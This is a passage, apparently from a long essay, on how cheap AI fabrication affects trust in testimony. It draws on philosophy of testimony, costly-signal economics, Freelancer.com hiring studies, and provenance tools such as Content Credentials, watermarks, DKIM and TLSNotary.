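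Rini might reply that cameras can influence people who aren't thinking about them. She compares recordings to a lens put in place before you were born, which is hard to see because you have always looked through it. That may be true, but it makes her claim difficult to test. A better reply is that Sorell's narrower version is worrying enough. Accusations of assault, fraud or harassment are disputed testimony, and these are the cases where people most need to know whom to believe. Adam also fears the police more because they can get the camera footage.

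Sorell also doubts that backstop crises would unsettle the public as Rini expects. In 1974 a few news sources largely agreed on the facts, and most Americans followed them closely. Audiences are now so divided that a disputed tape may never have everyone's attention at once. He adds that recordings were not authoritative even before deepfakes. Millions of people watched the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol live, and many of them later denied or explained away what they had seen. Rini's side can answer that a liar has to answer to judges and employers as well as loyal supporters. Sorell himself notes that prosecutors used recordings of the attack as corroboration.

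Diamantis and colleagues reverse Rini's view, arguing that testimony can support recordings, as when a person who was present vouches for a video. Their history of evidence law offers a rough test of whether testimony needs recordings. Courts in England and America long refused to hear witnesses with a stake in the outcome, including the parties themselves, because they seemed too likely to lie. Legislatures began to lift these bans in the 1840s, before the first known sound recording in 1857, and courts counted on opponents and juries to expose liars. This suggests that people can rely on testimony without recordings where something else makes lying risky.

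Cavedon-Taylor's *Deepfakes* surveys this debate and rejects none of Rini's premises. Rini builds on his earlier work, which holds that people believe what a photograph shows unless they have a reason not to. He instead criticizes some optimists' hope that fakes will become harmless once they are so common that nobody believes them. He argues that a fake can damage people by association even when viewers know it is fake, and that internet trolling still hurt people after it became normal. The optimists' hope would not answer Rini's argument anyway, since widespread disbelief is what she fears.

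### Wilde's institutional backstops

If recordings can no longer serve as the backstop, institutions might. Wilde (2025) argues in *Pyrite or Panic?* that they offer better backstops than digital tools do. A digital backstop examines the file, for example with detection software. An institution such as a court can also question the people who made and shared the file, and punish them for lying. Wilde's approach is close to Habgood-Coote's, and he too discusses the role of fakery over the centuries, in *Rethinking Deepfake Response with Gavin Wilde* (2025), a podcast by the website Lawfare.

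This approach has an advantage over detection because an institution can seek evidence beyond the file itself. A court can order a company to hand over its own copy of a disputed message, and that copy is useful however good forgeries have become. There is some evidence that courts are coping. *The Ongoing Fight to Keep Evidence Intact*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reports that attempts to escape blame by calling real recordings fake have so far failed in court.

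But institutions only help people who trust them. Tech Policy Press' *In Post Authenticity AI Age Knowledge Institutions Matter More Than Ever* argues that any such backstop depends on the legitimacy of the institutions behind it, which is eroding. A certificate of authenticity doesn't help someone who distrusts the certifier. Digital tools have the same problem, because somebody has to run them and announce the result.

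Institutions are also slow, and they have often disbelieved the people who most needed them. Rini points out that phone videos of police violence let Black Americans confront a public that had not taken their word for it. Philosophers call this kind of disbelief testimonial injustice. People in that position would lose a great deal if video stopped counting as evidence and the decision went back to officials. Wilde's proposal is strongest where an institution has the power to investigate and a record of listening to the people who complain to it.

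### Accounts of private experience

Rini limits her argument to public events. Most people don't expect anyone to record what they say at home, so recordings never did much to keep testimony about private life honest. Most abuse in private isn't filmed, and a camera can't show how much someone's back hurts. People who believed such accounts relied on other things, such as what they knew of the speaker or how she answered questions. Deepfakes therefore can't do much to weaken trust in these accounts by making recordings less reliable.

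There are important exceptions. Sorell observes that people tend to commit discreditable acts in private places they control, so the recordings that expose them are often secret. The actress Ambra Battilana Gutierrez recorded the film producer Harvey Weinstein apparently admitting that he had touched her breast. In 2018 a senior Japanese finance official, Junichi Fukuda, denied sexually harassing a reporter during an interview, but she had recorded him on her phone. He said he could not tell whether the voice was his, because he only ever heard it "through my own body", but he soon had to resign. Today, an official in his position could blame a voice generator. Sorell notes that the Weinstein recording's poor sound made it more believable, since a hidden microphone would produce poor sound, but a forger can imitate that too.

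Many private accounts describe events that nobody could have recorded. Easier fabrication probably affects trust in these accounts mainly by increasing the number of false ones. Suppose an online support forum receives 100 true accounts of abuse a year and 5 invented ones, so about 95% are true. If the number of invented accounts rises to 50, only about 67% are true, and each of the 100 truthful people becomes harder to believe even though they have done nothing differently.

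People could invent stories of abuse or illness long before language models. A model helps most when someone wants many different stories, for instance to fill a set of fake fundraising pages or to smear a clinic with complaints from patients who don't exist. It helps much less with deceiving a sister or a family doctor, which takes only one story, kept up in person for years. The rise in false claims is therefore likely to be concentrated among strangers online, and it would be a mistake to doubt a patient in a consulting room because of it.

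### General and particular reasons for doubt

A reader who knows that a third of that forum's accounts are invented has a *general* reason to doubt each of them. A *particular* reason concerns one account or its writer, for example that she has given two different dates for the same night. Philosophers use the term *defeater* for a reason that cancels someone's entitlement to believe something. Particular reasons can clearly be defeaters, but it is harder to say when a general reason is strong enough to be one.

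The mere possibility of a fake is too weak a reason for distrust. René Descartes imagined a demon that deceives him about everything, but most philosophers today think people can trust their eyes anyway, because nothing suggests that the demon exists. Diamantis and colleagues contrast this with a woman who believes she is hearing her favorite band at a rave where hallucinogens are plentiful. She might easily have taken one without realizing it, so even if the band really is playing, she doesn't know that it is. They argue that deepfakes are like the drugs at the rave, at least in a lawsuit, where each side has a motive to fake evidence.

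Whether cheap fabrication weakens trust depends largely on how common the fakes are and where they appear. Cavedon-Taylor describes a variant of the radiologist case in which a hacker has altered only one scan in the batch. Most people would say that the radiologist still knows a healthy scan when he sees one. Sorell remarks that deepfakes on servers in Antarctica matter less to him in London than those on sites he regularly visits. Learning that a third of the stories on a forum are fake is therefore a strong reason to doubt an account posted there, while the fact that AI can write fake stories of abuse is a weak one.

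A strong general reason to suspect fabrication on the forum is a defeater for every account there, so even anti-reductionists, who follow Reid in trusting testimony by default, now need some positive reason to believe any one of them. Reductionists, who follow Hume, already required positive reasons. For them, the news about the forum lowers their initial estimate of how likely an account is to be true, and it weakens some of the reasons they used to accept, such as a wealth of consistent detail. In practice, both would now look for something that distinguishes a particular writer from those who made up their accounts.

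Reductionists and anti-reductionists would differ if the alarm proved false. Suppose the forum's moderators find they miscounted and hardly any of the accounts were invented. An anti-reductionist can immediately believe the writers again, because the only reason for doubt is gone, while a reductionist still needs evidence that the writers are reliable. This matters when warnings about AI fakes are exaggerated, since a listener who demands proof after every scare will keep disbelieving honest people.

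A general reason for doubt is much weaker when the listener knows the speaker well. If a friend who has been honest for twenty years says that someone mugged her last night, the share of invented muggings on the internet is close to irrelevant, because it describes anonymous strangers and the listener has far better evidence about her. Her honesty also doesn't depend much on cameras, since she would lose a friend if she were caught lying, as she would have before smartphones existed. Even Rini's gloomiest prediction concerns only the testimony of strangers.

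When fabrication is easy, a speaker we know may still honestly repeat a falsehood. Nixon's aides assured the public that he was innocent, and many of his supporters felt betrayed when the tape showed that he had used them to pass on a lie. Similarly, when a friend forwards a shocking video, her honesty is good evidence that she believes it, but not that she has checked it. If she filmed it herself, her word supports it directly.

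The listener may also be wrong about who is speaking. In 2019 fraudsters used fake audio to take roughly £200,000 from the chief executive of a British energy firm. Tech Policy Press' *What It Now Takes to Establish a Fact* raises the problem of how a reporter on a video call can be confident of the other person's identity. A friend's twenty years of honesty don't help if the voice on the phone belongs to someone else. The listener can check by hanging up and calling the friend on her usual number.

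## Which signals of honesty are still costly to fake?

Calling a friend back on her usual number works as a check because an impostor would need to control her phone as well as imitate her voice, while the friend only has to pick up. Economists call an act like answering that call a *costly signal*, one that shows honesty or quality because it is harder for dishonest senders than for honest ones. The idea goes back to Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that employers could learn about applicants from their degrees even if the courses taught nothing useful, because able students find a degree easier to earn.

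Suppose a charity gives emergency grants to tenants whose landlords have threatened them, and asks each applicant for a long, dated account of what happened. Being believed is worth 10 units to any applicant. On the same scale, the effort of writing the account is 2 for an honest tenant, who only has to remember, and 14 for a forger, who has to invent weeks of events that fit together. An honest tenant gains 8 by applying and a forger would lose 4, so only honest tenants apply, and the charity can believe every account it receives.

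If an LLM cuts the forger's cost to 1, he gains 9 by applying. Everyone then sends an account, so the charity learns nothing from receiving one and can rely only on the base rate. Honest tenants still spend 2 on the account as long as the charity demands it. Making the account cheaper for honest tenants too would not help the charity, because the gap between the two costs had kept forgers out.

The signal works only while the value of being believed lies between the honest person's cost and the forger's. A tool that lowered the forger's cost from 14 to 11 would change nothing, but a further drop to 9 would make forgery worthwhile for every forger. Higher stakes can have the same effect without any AI. If the grant were worth 20, a forger would profit even after paying 14. Evidence that is good enough for a small refund may therefore be too weak for a large settlement.

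### Cheap talk and the cost of lying

Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for statements that people can make without expense or effort, whether true or false. Barton (2022) explains in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences* that cheap talk conveys nothing when the speaker prefers the same response whatever the truth is. If one message won a grant and another did not, every applicant would send the winning message. Cheap talk can inform when the speaker and listener want partly the same thing. For example, a patient with a stomach ache usually wants the right treatment, and a false description would get her the wrong one.

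Most people also dislike lying. Barton finds that even a slight aversion, which matters only when a person is otherwise indifferent between lying and telling the truth, can make communication possible in some simple settings. An aversion that slight offers little protection against a forger who stands to gain 10.

In *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018) describe a scale devised by the economist Navin Kartik. It runs from cheap talk, where lying costs nothing, to verifiable disclosure, where lying is infinitely costly, so people can only tell the truth or stay silent. Most testimony falls in between. A liar may lose a friend, a job or a lawsuit, but only if somebody finds out. If he has a 20% chance of exposure and would then lose 60, lying costs him 12 on average, more than the 10 he hopes to gain.

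An LLM makes a false account easy to write, but the liar still faces the penalty if caught. Easy fabrication therefore does the most damage where exposure was already unlikely or the penalty was mild. It can also make exposure less likely. If a more consistent story halves the liar's risk of exposure to 10%, his expected penalty falls to 6 and the lie becomes worthwhile. Penalties burden honest people less than signals do, because an honest speaker is penalized only when she is mistaken for a liar. But even a 5% risk of that mistake would give her an expected penalty of 3, more than the tenant spent on her written account.

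### What happened to job applications

The best evidence on how a written signal loses its value comes from hiring. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short digital jobs and freelancers apply with a written proposal and a price. Their data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They compared applications from before and after the release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. In April 2023 the website also introduced a tool that wrote proposals for freelancers, and employers could not see who had used it.

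Galdin and Silbert measured how closely a proposal fitted its job by having a language model, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, grade it from 0 to 2 on each of nine criteria. Five criteria, which counted double, were specific to the job, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the goal of the task. The other four covered general quality, such as clear English and relevant experience. A worker who had sent nearly the same text to another employer got zero on the five job-specific criteria. The combined scores ran from 0 to 18.

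Before ChatGPT, tailoring worked much as Spence's theory predicts. The same worker wrote a more tailored proposal when she spent longer on it, and workers who spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Increasing tailoring by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores are spread) improved a worker's chances as much as cutting her price by $25.67. Workers took an average of only 1.47 minutes from opening the job post to applying. Even this small effort could separate applicants because each application had little chance of success, so few people bothered without a good reason.

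After March 2024, the average tailoring score was 7.50, up from 5.16 before ChatGPT, and proposals written with the website's tool averaged 11.88. An increase of one standard deviation was now worth only $14.85 to employers, even though scores were more spread out. Employers had reason to care less about tailoring, because a well-tailored proposal no longer predicted a five-star result. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer scored lower.

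These comparisons do not show who lost work, so Galdin and Silbert built a model of the market before ChatGPT and simulated what would happen if employers could no longer learn anything from written proposals and nothing else changed. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost work when employers relied more on price. Winning bids fell by about 5%, which roughly compensated employers for hiring weaker workers, so workers bore almost all of the loss.

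The simulation describes an extreme case. Employers on the real website still put some value on tailoring in 2024, so the actual shift in hiring by then was probably smaller.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) looked more closely at the launch of the website's tool, using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a cover letter shared with the job post, and counted a callback when an employer started a private conversation with the applicant. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 52%. Workers used the tool for only about 17% of applications, but employers also gave less weight to tailoring in letters written without it. The link to callbacks weakened by 36% for those letters, compared with 70% for letters written with the tool. Some applicants who didn't use the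 tool may have used ChatGPT, but those who wrote their letters entirely themselves also got less credit for tailoring.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. This is compatible with Galdin and Silbert's simulation, in which hiring falls by only 1.5%. The harm in the simulation is in which workers get the jobs, which totals don't measure.

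For full-time jobs, the evidence comes from two experiments by Tilburg University researchers in *Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026). In the first, 137 students had an hour to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo, and a randomly chosen group could use ChatGPT. Recruiters from the four companies, who did not know about the two groups, rated the ChatGPT group's letters more than 0.2 standard deviations higher, and the weaker applicants gained most. But the recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the ChatGPT group. They cared mainly about motivation and clarity, and ChatGPT improved neither, although students repeatedly asked it to help explain their motivation. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39% but made the letters harder to read by using longer words.

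In the second experiment, 401 recruiters judged a sample of the same letters. Telling them which applicants had used an LLM did not change their ratings on average, but it made them favor strong letters written without one. Recruiters who had to guess which applicants had used an LLM did no better than chance. The students had used GPT-3.5, the free version in spring 2024. A current model, given a few facts about the applicant, could probably write a much more convincing paragraph about motivation.

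### From cover letters to personal testimony

All of these studies concern job applications, in which people try to show that they are able or keen, whereas people giving testimony try to show that an event happened. But detail used to come easily to people who had lived through an event, much as tailoring came easily to capable freelancers, and an LLM now supplies both to anyone. Listeners will probably discount detailed accounts as employers discounted tailored letters, even when the accounts come from people who had no help.

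The Freelancer.com figures probably overstate the loss for testimony from people whom others can identify. An applicant who polishes a cover letter is not lying and risks very little, whereas someone who invents an assault or a dismissal risks exposure. The figures may be a better guide to anonymous posts, whose writers also have little to fear.

Testimony is worse off in other respects. Employers could check ratings and work histories, and they eventually saw the finished job, but a stranger reading an account of abuse has no ratings to check and may never learn whether it was true. Readers who become too suspicious may therefore never discover their mistake, and they may become suspicious quickly. On Freelancer.com, the discount appeared within a month of the tool's launch, even among employers who had not hired there recently. Cui and colleagues suggest that these employers may have heard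 public discussion of generative AI or noticed an unusual number of polished letters.

Some discounting may improve judgments. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that applicants' access to AI can either increase or decrease an evaluator's mistakes. A decrease seems plausible where evaluators had relied on a misleading clue. For example, a bank clerk who used to doubt complaints written in poor English can no longer do so once all the complaints are fluent.

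### When honest people have to send more

AI can harm honest people even if a signal still works. Suppose the charity can choose how many pages to require, and each page costs an honest tenant 1 and a forger 5. Three pages would cost the tenant 3 and the forger 15, which is enough to deter him. If AI lowers the forger's cost to 2 a page, the charity has to require six pages, which cost the tenant 6 and the forger 12. The charity can still tell exactly who is honest, but every honest tenant is 3 worse off. If the forger's cost fell to 1 a page, the same as the tenant's, no number of pages would distinguish them.

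Two theoretical papers from 2026 reach a similar result for workers who need to prove their ability. In Vaccari (2026), *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, easier imitation raises the amount that able workers must produce to stand out, and the extra work can outweigh the effort AI saves them. AI companies can profit by improving their tools for weaker applicants, which pushes stronger applicants to buy more help.

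Cetemen and Ozdenoren (2026), in *AI and the Market for Signals*, find that the most able workers work harder than before unless AI is very cheap. In education, where submitted work is valuable only as a signal, access to AI leaves no worker better off as long as employers can still tell everyone apart. Personal evidence is similar, because an extra page of recorded threats is also useful only as a signal.

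The obvious remedies have mixed results in these models. Vaccari distinguishes written work from "hard signals", such as a supervised work trial, for which AI is a poor substitute. Allowing more hard signals can make imitation harder, but employers can also learn less if an AI company responds by serving weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. Cetemen and Ozdenoren consider watermarks that would let employers reward only authenticated human work, and find that these can help or harm. Applied to testimony, such a rule would penalize an honest bank customer who had a chatbot write her complaint in English.

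In disclosure models where nobody can forge evidence, silence counts against a person because anyone with favorable evidence would show it. Easy forgery weakens that inference, which is why a missing screenshot stopped counting against the employees.

As long as forgery still takes some skill, evidence partly measures that skill. Cetemen and Ozdenoren describe work by Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik, who found that when manipulation becomes easier, the receiver learns less from a signal about what they want to know and more about how good the sender is at gaming it. Frankel and Kartik later showed that a decision maker can gain by committing in advance to underuse evidence that people can manipulate. The charity could do this by announcing that extra pages will earn little extra credit, which would give applicants less reason to pad their accounts.

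### When the cost falls on the wrong people

Requiring a costly signal can exclude honest people and let dishonest ones through. Suppose a website publishes accounts of abuse only under the writer's real name, and being believed is again worth 10. A frightened survivor rates the danger of naming herself at 12, because her abuser may find her. An organized fraudster can pay somebody 3 to lend a name. The survivor would lose 2 overall by publishing, so she stays silent, while the fraudster gains 7 and submits his story. Every account on the website is then false, so the names that readers take as a sign of honesty are actually a sign of fraud.

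Spence's argument holds only if the signal costs dishonest people more than honest ones, which a high cost doesn't guarantee. Survivors also face different costs. If half of them have moved far away and face a cost of only 5, they will publish while the others stay silent. Readers will then see some true accounts, but mostly from the people who were safest.

Changing who learns the name can make coming forward less costly for a survivor than for a fraudster. If the survivor gives her name in confidence to a single caseworker, her cost might fall to 4. If the caseworker then checks the story with other people, the fraudster's expected cost might rise to 11, so only the survivor comes forward.

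### What still costs a liar more

A record held by someone with no stake in the dispute is among the hardest things for a liar to fake, because he would have to alter a bank's or a phone company's files instead of his own. Honest people face fees, delays and a loss of privacy when they obtain such records. A patient who proves one hospital visit, for example, may have to reveal others. People paid in cash may have no records to show.

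AI mainly undermines trust in copies. Anyone can now produce a convincing bank statement, so the recipient needs to get the statement directly from the bank, or use a signed file where the bank provides one. Some genuine records only show what somebody said. For example, a police report of a theft shows that someone reported a theft that day. Someone could use an LLM to send matching false reports to the police, a landlord and an insurer, and later produce three genuine records of a theft that never happened.

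Employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation when tailoring lost its value. Cui and colleagues found that the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks became 22% stronger. A liar can immediately lose a good reputation that took years to build. That risk also gives weight to people who vouch for others. A professor writing in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school publication, argues that a recommendation keeps its value even if AI helps write the letter, because the person recommending puts a valuable reputation at risk.

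Relying on reputation puts newcomers at a disadvantage. In Galdin and Silbert's data from before ChatGPT, 71% of the workers had not yet won a job on the website. Reputation was also a poor replacement for good proposals, since it and the other characteristics that employers could see accounted for only about 3% of the variation in workers' estimated ability. The age of an online account is even weaker evidence, because AI agents can run hundreds of accounts for years, posting harmless comments until their owner needs them. A reputation among people who know the speaker in person is much harder to fake.

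Live questioning helps test honesty because inventing an answer on the spot is usually harder than remembering one. Galdin, in Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, recommends that employers use live conversations, live tests and trial contracts for perhaps the first 10% of a job. Questioning takes time for both sides and is harder on a witness if the subject is painful. Trauma, nerves or a second language can also make an honest person hesitate, and if the questioner treats hesitation as a sign of lying, the interview becomes harder for that person than for a practiced fraudster.

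A liar questioned by text can already use an LLM to avoid most of the time pressure. On a video call, a model can process the spoken questions and display answers on his screen while other software changes his face and voice. Asking about small facts, such as which way a workplace door opened, helps only if the questioner knows the answer.

Meeting in person makes it harder to use AI unseen. Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite an experiment at a British university in which examiners missed 94% of AI-written exam answers. They also note that the accountancy body ACCA began moving its exams back to test centers in March 2026. For testimony, physical presence helps mainly by limiting how many false accounts one person can produce. One person can post forty accounts of abuse in an afternoon, but would need thirty-nine accomplices to bring forty complainants to an office, and the expense would rise with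 each appearance.

Appearing in person shows that someone exists, but not that their story is true. Proof of personhood tries to establish that the person exists without requiring travel. Travel is hardest for people who are ill, live far away, can't leave work or are hiding from someone, whereas a fraud ring can buy train tickets. An LLM can't attend in anyone's place, but it can write a hired impostor's story and rehearse the likely questions with him.

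Legal liability, such as the penalty for lying under oath, should in principle place almost no burden on honest witnesses. In practice, a wealthy opponent may sue an honest witness, or a court may wrongly disbelieve her. Fines also deter people with savings more than fraudsters with none, and they hardly deter someone who posts from abroad under a false name.

Pawlick and colleagues model a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when a sender lies. They prove that a detector designed to catch more lies encourages more honesty than one designed to raise fewer false alarms. But every sender in their game wants to mislead the receiver. Where most witnesses are honest, frequent false alarms would mostly hurt honest people, as those from the insurer's photo detector did.

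AI weakens liability by making liars harder to expose, since it can make their stories more consistent and invent identities for them. Lawmakers could respond with harsher penalties. If a liar's risk of exposure fell from 20% to 10%, doubling the penalty from 60 to 120 would keep his expected penalty at 12. But it would also double the expected penalty for an honest witness with a 5% risk of being wrongly disbelieved, from 3 to 6. A witness from a group that courts often disbelieve might face a 10% risk. Her expected penalty would be 12, the same as the liar's, which would give her good reason to stay silent.

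## What can provenance records prove?

*Provenance* is the record of where an artifact came from and how people have changed it. It gives the recipient something else to check, since looking harder at a photo or document rarely exposes a liar. The most widely supported system for digital files is Content Credentials, an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It attaches signed information about a file's origin to the file.

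### One photo, from camera to viewer

Suppose the neighbor who saw a van back into a parked car photographs it with a phone that supports Content Credentials.

1. The phone saves the photo and computes its *hash*, a short string of characters that depends on the whole file. Changing a single pixel gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same one.
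2. The phone writes a *manifest*, a list of statements about the photo, such as the time, the phone's model and the fact that a camera took it. The manifest also contains the hash.
3. The phone signs the manifest with a secret key. A certificate from a recognized authority tells others whose key it is.
4. The neighbor crops the photo to remove a passer-by. If her editing software supports the standard, it adds a new manifest that records the crop, includes a hash of the cropped picture and keeps the earlier manifest as history. The software then signs the new manifest.
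5. The car owner's insurer opens the photo in a validation tool. The tool looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signer's certificate is valid and on a list of trusted signers, and computes the hash again to see whether it matches.

If someone edits the license plate in a photo using software that ignores the standard, the hashes no longer match and the check fails. Anyone can also delete the manifest, which leaves an ordinary photo with no credentials.

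A successful check establishes who signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. As the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) notes, the signed statements may still be false. The owner of an ordinary computer can modify any program on it, including the one that writes manifests, and so get a valid signature on a false statement. Phones are safer because they protect apps from each other and from the phone's owner. Since version 2.3 of the standard, certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is, but websites have not settled how to show this to viewers.

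Apple (2026) objects on its security blog that cameras using the C2PA standard sign a picture only after software has processed it, so an attacker who controls the software can replace the picture first. In Apple's alternative, an iPhone 18 Pro feature called Apple Reference Image, the camera sensor signs the raw data immediately after capture. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, explains that each sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the secret half. If the photographer chooses, Apple's servers later check the sensor's signature and turn the data into a viewable picture that carries Apple's own signature. The photographer can still edit the normal copy, and viewers can compare it with the reference image.

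Apple also uses signed timestamps instead of relying on the phone's clock. The phone fetches one about every 15 minutes and another after each reference photo. If the neighbor's phone received timestamps at 2:05 and 2:17, she took the photo between those times. That would be useful if the van's driver said he had left at noon.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark is a pattern of tiny changes to a picture or sound that people don't notice but a matching decoder can read. It holds much less information than a manifest, often just an identification number or a sign that AI made the file. Because the watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, it often survives compression and other processing that would remove a manifest.

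An AI generator's watermark is good evidence that AI made or edited the file, and one such watermark exposed the staff badge in the food-delivery hoax. But a photo without a detectable watermark could easily still be fake. Young and colleagues note that decoders both miss watermarks and report ones that aren't there, that skilled attackers can remove or forge watermarks, and that malicious content from open-source generators won't carry them.

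A watermark may also become weaker evidence of fakery as honest people's software starts adding it. Apple (2026) said when it announced the iPhone 18 Pro in September that a later update would put Google's SynthID watermark in most edited images. The watermark alone would then not show whether a van was invented or somebody had just tidied up a photo of a real one with an AI eraser.

Fingerprinting software computes a short code from a picture's general appearance, without adding anything to the file, and looks for the same code in a database. The code is a *soft hash*, which stays the same when the picture changes slightly, whereas any change to a file alters the kind of hash used in a manifest. An insurer could use fingerprints to discover that a customer's "new" dent appeared in someone else's claim last year. The method can't identify a picture that nobody has registered, such as the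 neighbor's. It can also match two different pictures, or miss a small change that matters, such as one digit on a license plate, so a person needs to look at each match.

### What Microsoft's study found

Young and colleagues worked out what a validation tool would find after someone attacked or damaged a file that originally had credentials, a watermark and a registered fingerprint. The credentials can match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark and fingerprint checks each have five possible results. The researchers identified 60 combinations of results, and 20 of them allowed *high-confidence validation*. In those cases, the tool can establish that the file is an exact copy of the one that was signed, and that nobody has changed the signer's statements about it.

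All 20 combinations rely on a matching hash. The hash comes either from a valid manifest still in the file or, if the manifest is missing, from a stored copy that a watermark leads to. Fingerprints alone never gave high confidence.

A tool could not necessarily validate a third of real files, because the 60 combinations are not equally common. According to the study, most files will probably produce no result until credentials are more widespread. The analysis also assumes that a company creates and signs the media on its own secure servers, as an AI image service can. A conventional offline camera can't meet that standard unless it has secure hardware. For now, it is therefore easier to confirm that a picture came from an AI company's generator than that it came from a conventional camera.

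A file can also drop out of the high-confidence group without any dishonesty. If a website removes the manifest and compresses the photo, a watermark may still lead to the stored manifest, but the hash won't match. The tool cannot distinguish this compression from an edit to the license plate.

The study therefore advises that public tools show only high-confidence results, because people who put too much trust in an uncertain result, such as a partial match, could accept an altered picture or reject a genuine one. Forensic investigators could still see the weaker results and weigh them against other evidence. Under this policy, the public tool will often have nothing to report. Young and colleagues suggest that tools might eventually need to state when they cannot determine a file's provenance, since viewers who are used to credentials may grow suspicious of files without them.

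They also describe "reversal" attacks, which make real media look fake or fake media look real. Someone might use an AI tool to make a trivial change to a genuine photo. The tool correctly records the edit, but a website that reduces this record to the label "AI" makes the whole picture look invented. If someone did this to the neighbor's photo, the van's driver could use the label to dismiss it, even though every signature would be valid. Viewers could judge the edit if the website showed the original picture and marked what had changed. An attacker could also try to make a generated image look real by attaching false camera credentials, for example with a stolen certificate. This may work until someone notices the theft and the trust list is up to date.

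Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist who was not involved in Microsoft's study, thought that if the whole industry adopted the study's approach, the public would be much harder to deceive, though the problem would not be entirely solved. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* reports his view and adds that Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow the study's recommendations in its own products.

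### What happens to a screenshot

These methods were designed mainly for photos, video and sound, but people in everyday disputes are more likely to have a screenshot. When the employee whose manager sent her threatening messages takes a screenshot of them, her phone saves a picture of whatever is on the screen. The new file has no connection to the messages on the company's or the messaging service's servers. If the manager had sent a photo with Content Credentials, the screenshot would not preserve them. She then sends the screenshot to the personnel department through an app that compresses it and removes most of the remaining metadata.

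The personnel department's validation tool finds no manifest, watermark or registered fingerprint, so it cannot determine where the file came from. It would return the same result for a forgery made in an ordinary photo editor. A forger who used a commercial image generator might leave a watermark, but a careful forger would avoid leaving one.

If phones signed every screenshot, a valid signature would show that a particular phone, or a phone of a particular model, displayed exactly these pixels at a particular time. That would rule out an image generator or later editing. It would not show that the manager wrote the messages. A friend could have sent them from a number that the employee had saved under the manager's name, and every statement in the manifest would still be true.

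Photographing the screen with a more secure camera does not help. Apple Reference Image can confirm what reached the sensor, but the sensor records invented messages on a screen just as it records real ones. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers raised this objection soon after Apple published the design. Apple checks the sensor data for fraud, but Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether these checks look for photographs of screens, which other makers of secure camera apps have been doing for some time.

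The date may be the most useful part of a signed screenshot. If the employee's screenshot has a trusted timestamp from March and the company dismissed her in September, she can't have invented the messages in response to the dismissal. She could have staged them in March, but she would have needed a reason to plan that far ahead. If the screenshot was signed only the day before a hearing, she could have invented the messages after she was dismissed.

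### Emails, official records and websites

An original email is often much better evidence than a screenshot of one. Most large email services automatically sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). The signature normally covers the text, the sender's address and the date, and anyone can check it against a public key that the sender's domain publishes. If the manager sent his threats from his work address, the employee can show that the company's mail system signed those exact words. She can't forge the signature because the company or its email provider holds the secret key. The company could sign a false message, but it has no reason to fabricate evidence against itself.

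The employee has to keep the original message with its technical headers, since a printout, a screenshot or an ordinary forwarded copy loses the signature. She should also have someone check the signature soon, because companies replace their keys and may stop publishing the old ones. If an old secret key becomes public, anyone can forge messages with it. The signature also can't show who wrote the message. The manager may say that someone else used his account, but he then has to explain how they got into it.

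Banks and employers can confirm a payment or a job directly, and some also sign their PDF files or print a code that anyone can look up on the issuer's website. The recipient should find that website independently, since a forger can print the address of a site he controls. Newer digital credentials let the holder reveal only part of a signed record, so a former employee could prove her dates of employment without showing her salary. None of this helps if the employer refuses to cooperate, and she may need records from someone else, such as the tax office or the bank that received her wages.

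A person can also prove what a website displayed. Ordinary secure browsing assures a user that she is connected to the real website, but it doesn't let her prove to others what she saw. Her browser and the website share the session's secret keys, so she could use them to fabricate a convincing record. In newer protocols, such as TLSNotary, she shares control of those keys with an independent verifier while she loads the page. The verifier can't read the page, and the user can't forge the website's side of the exchange without the verifier's help. Afterwards she can reveal a chosen part, such as one message or an account balance, and prove that it came from the website.

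Such a proof would establish that the messaging website showed the threats as coming from a given account. That rules out a doctored screenshot and, if the website lists the manager's verified work account, a friend with a renamed contact. It wouldn't establish that the manager controlled the account, and the recipient must trust that the verifier wasn't the employee's accomplice. The method is still awkward for most people, and it can't recover messages that the website has deleted or that exist only in a phone app.

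### Why missing credentials prove little

Most genuine photos have no credentials, because most people use equipment that doesn't add them or share photos through services that strip them. Missing credentials are therefore weak evidence of fakery. The insurer from earlier received 10,000 photos a year, of which 200 were fake. Suppose that 5% of the genuine photos have valid credentials and none of the fakes do. The insurer can set aside 490 photos as very probably untampered. Among the 9,510 without credentials, the share of fakes is 2.1%, barely higher than the original 2%.

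If 90% of genuine photographs had credentials, the share of fakes among photographs without them would rise to 17%. That would justify a closer look, but five out of six customers without credentials would still be honest. Honest customers would face suspicion more often if they had old phones, relied on apps that strip credentials or had turned the feature off for their own safety. Young and colleagues make a similar point about people who film human rights abuses without access to such tools. Investigators may have to assess their recordings from other evidence.

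The rules about fakes can also mislead people about unmarked files. As more AI companies mark their output, viewers may start to assume that an unmarked picture is real. But careful forgers are the most likely to use a generator that leaves no mark, or to remove the mark from a picture that has one.

### Adoption and law in late 2026

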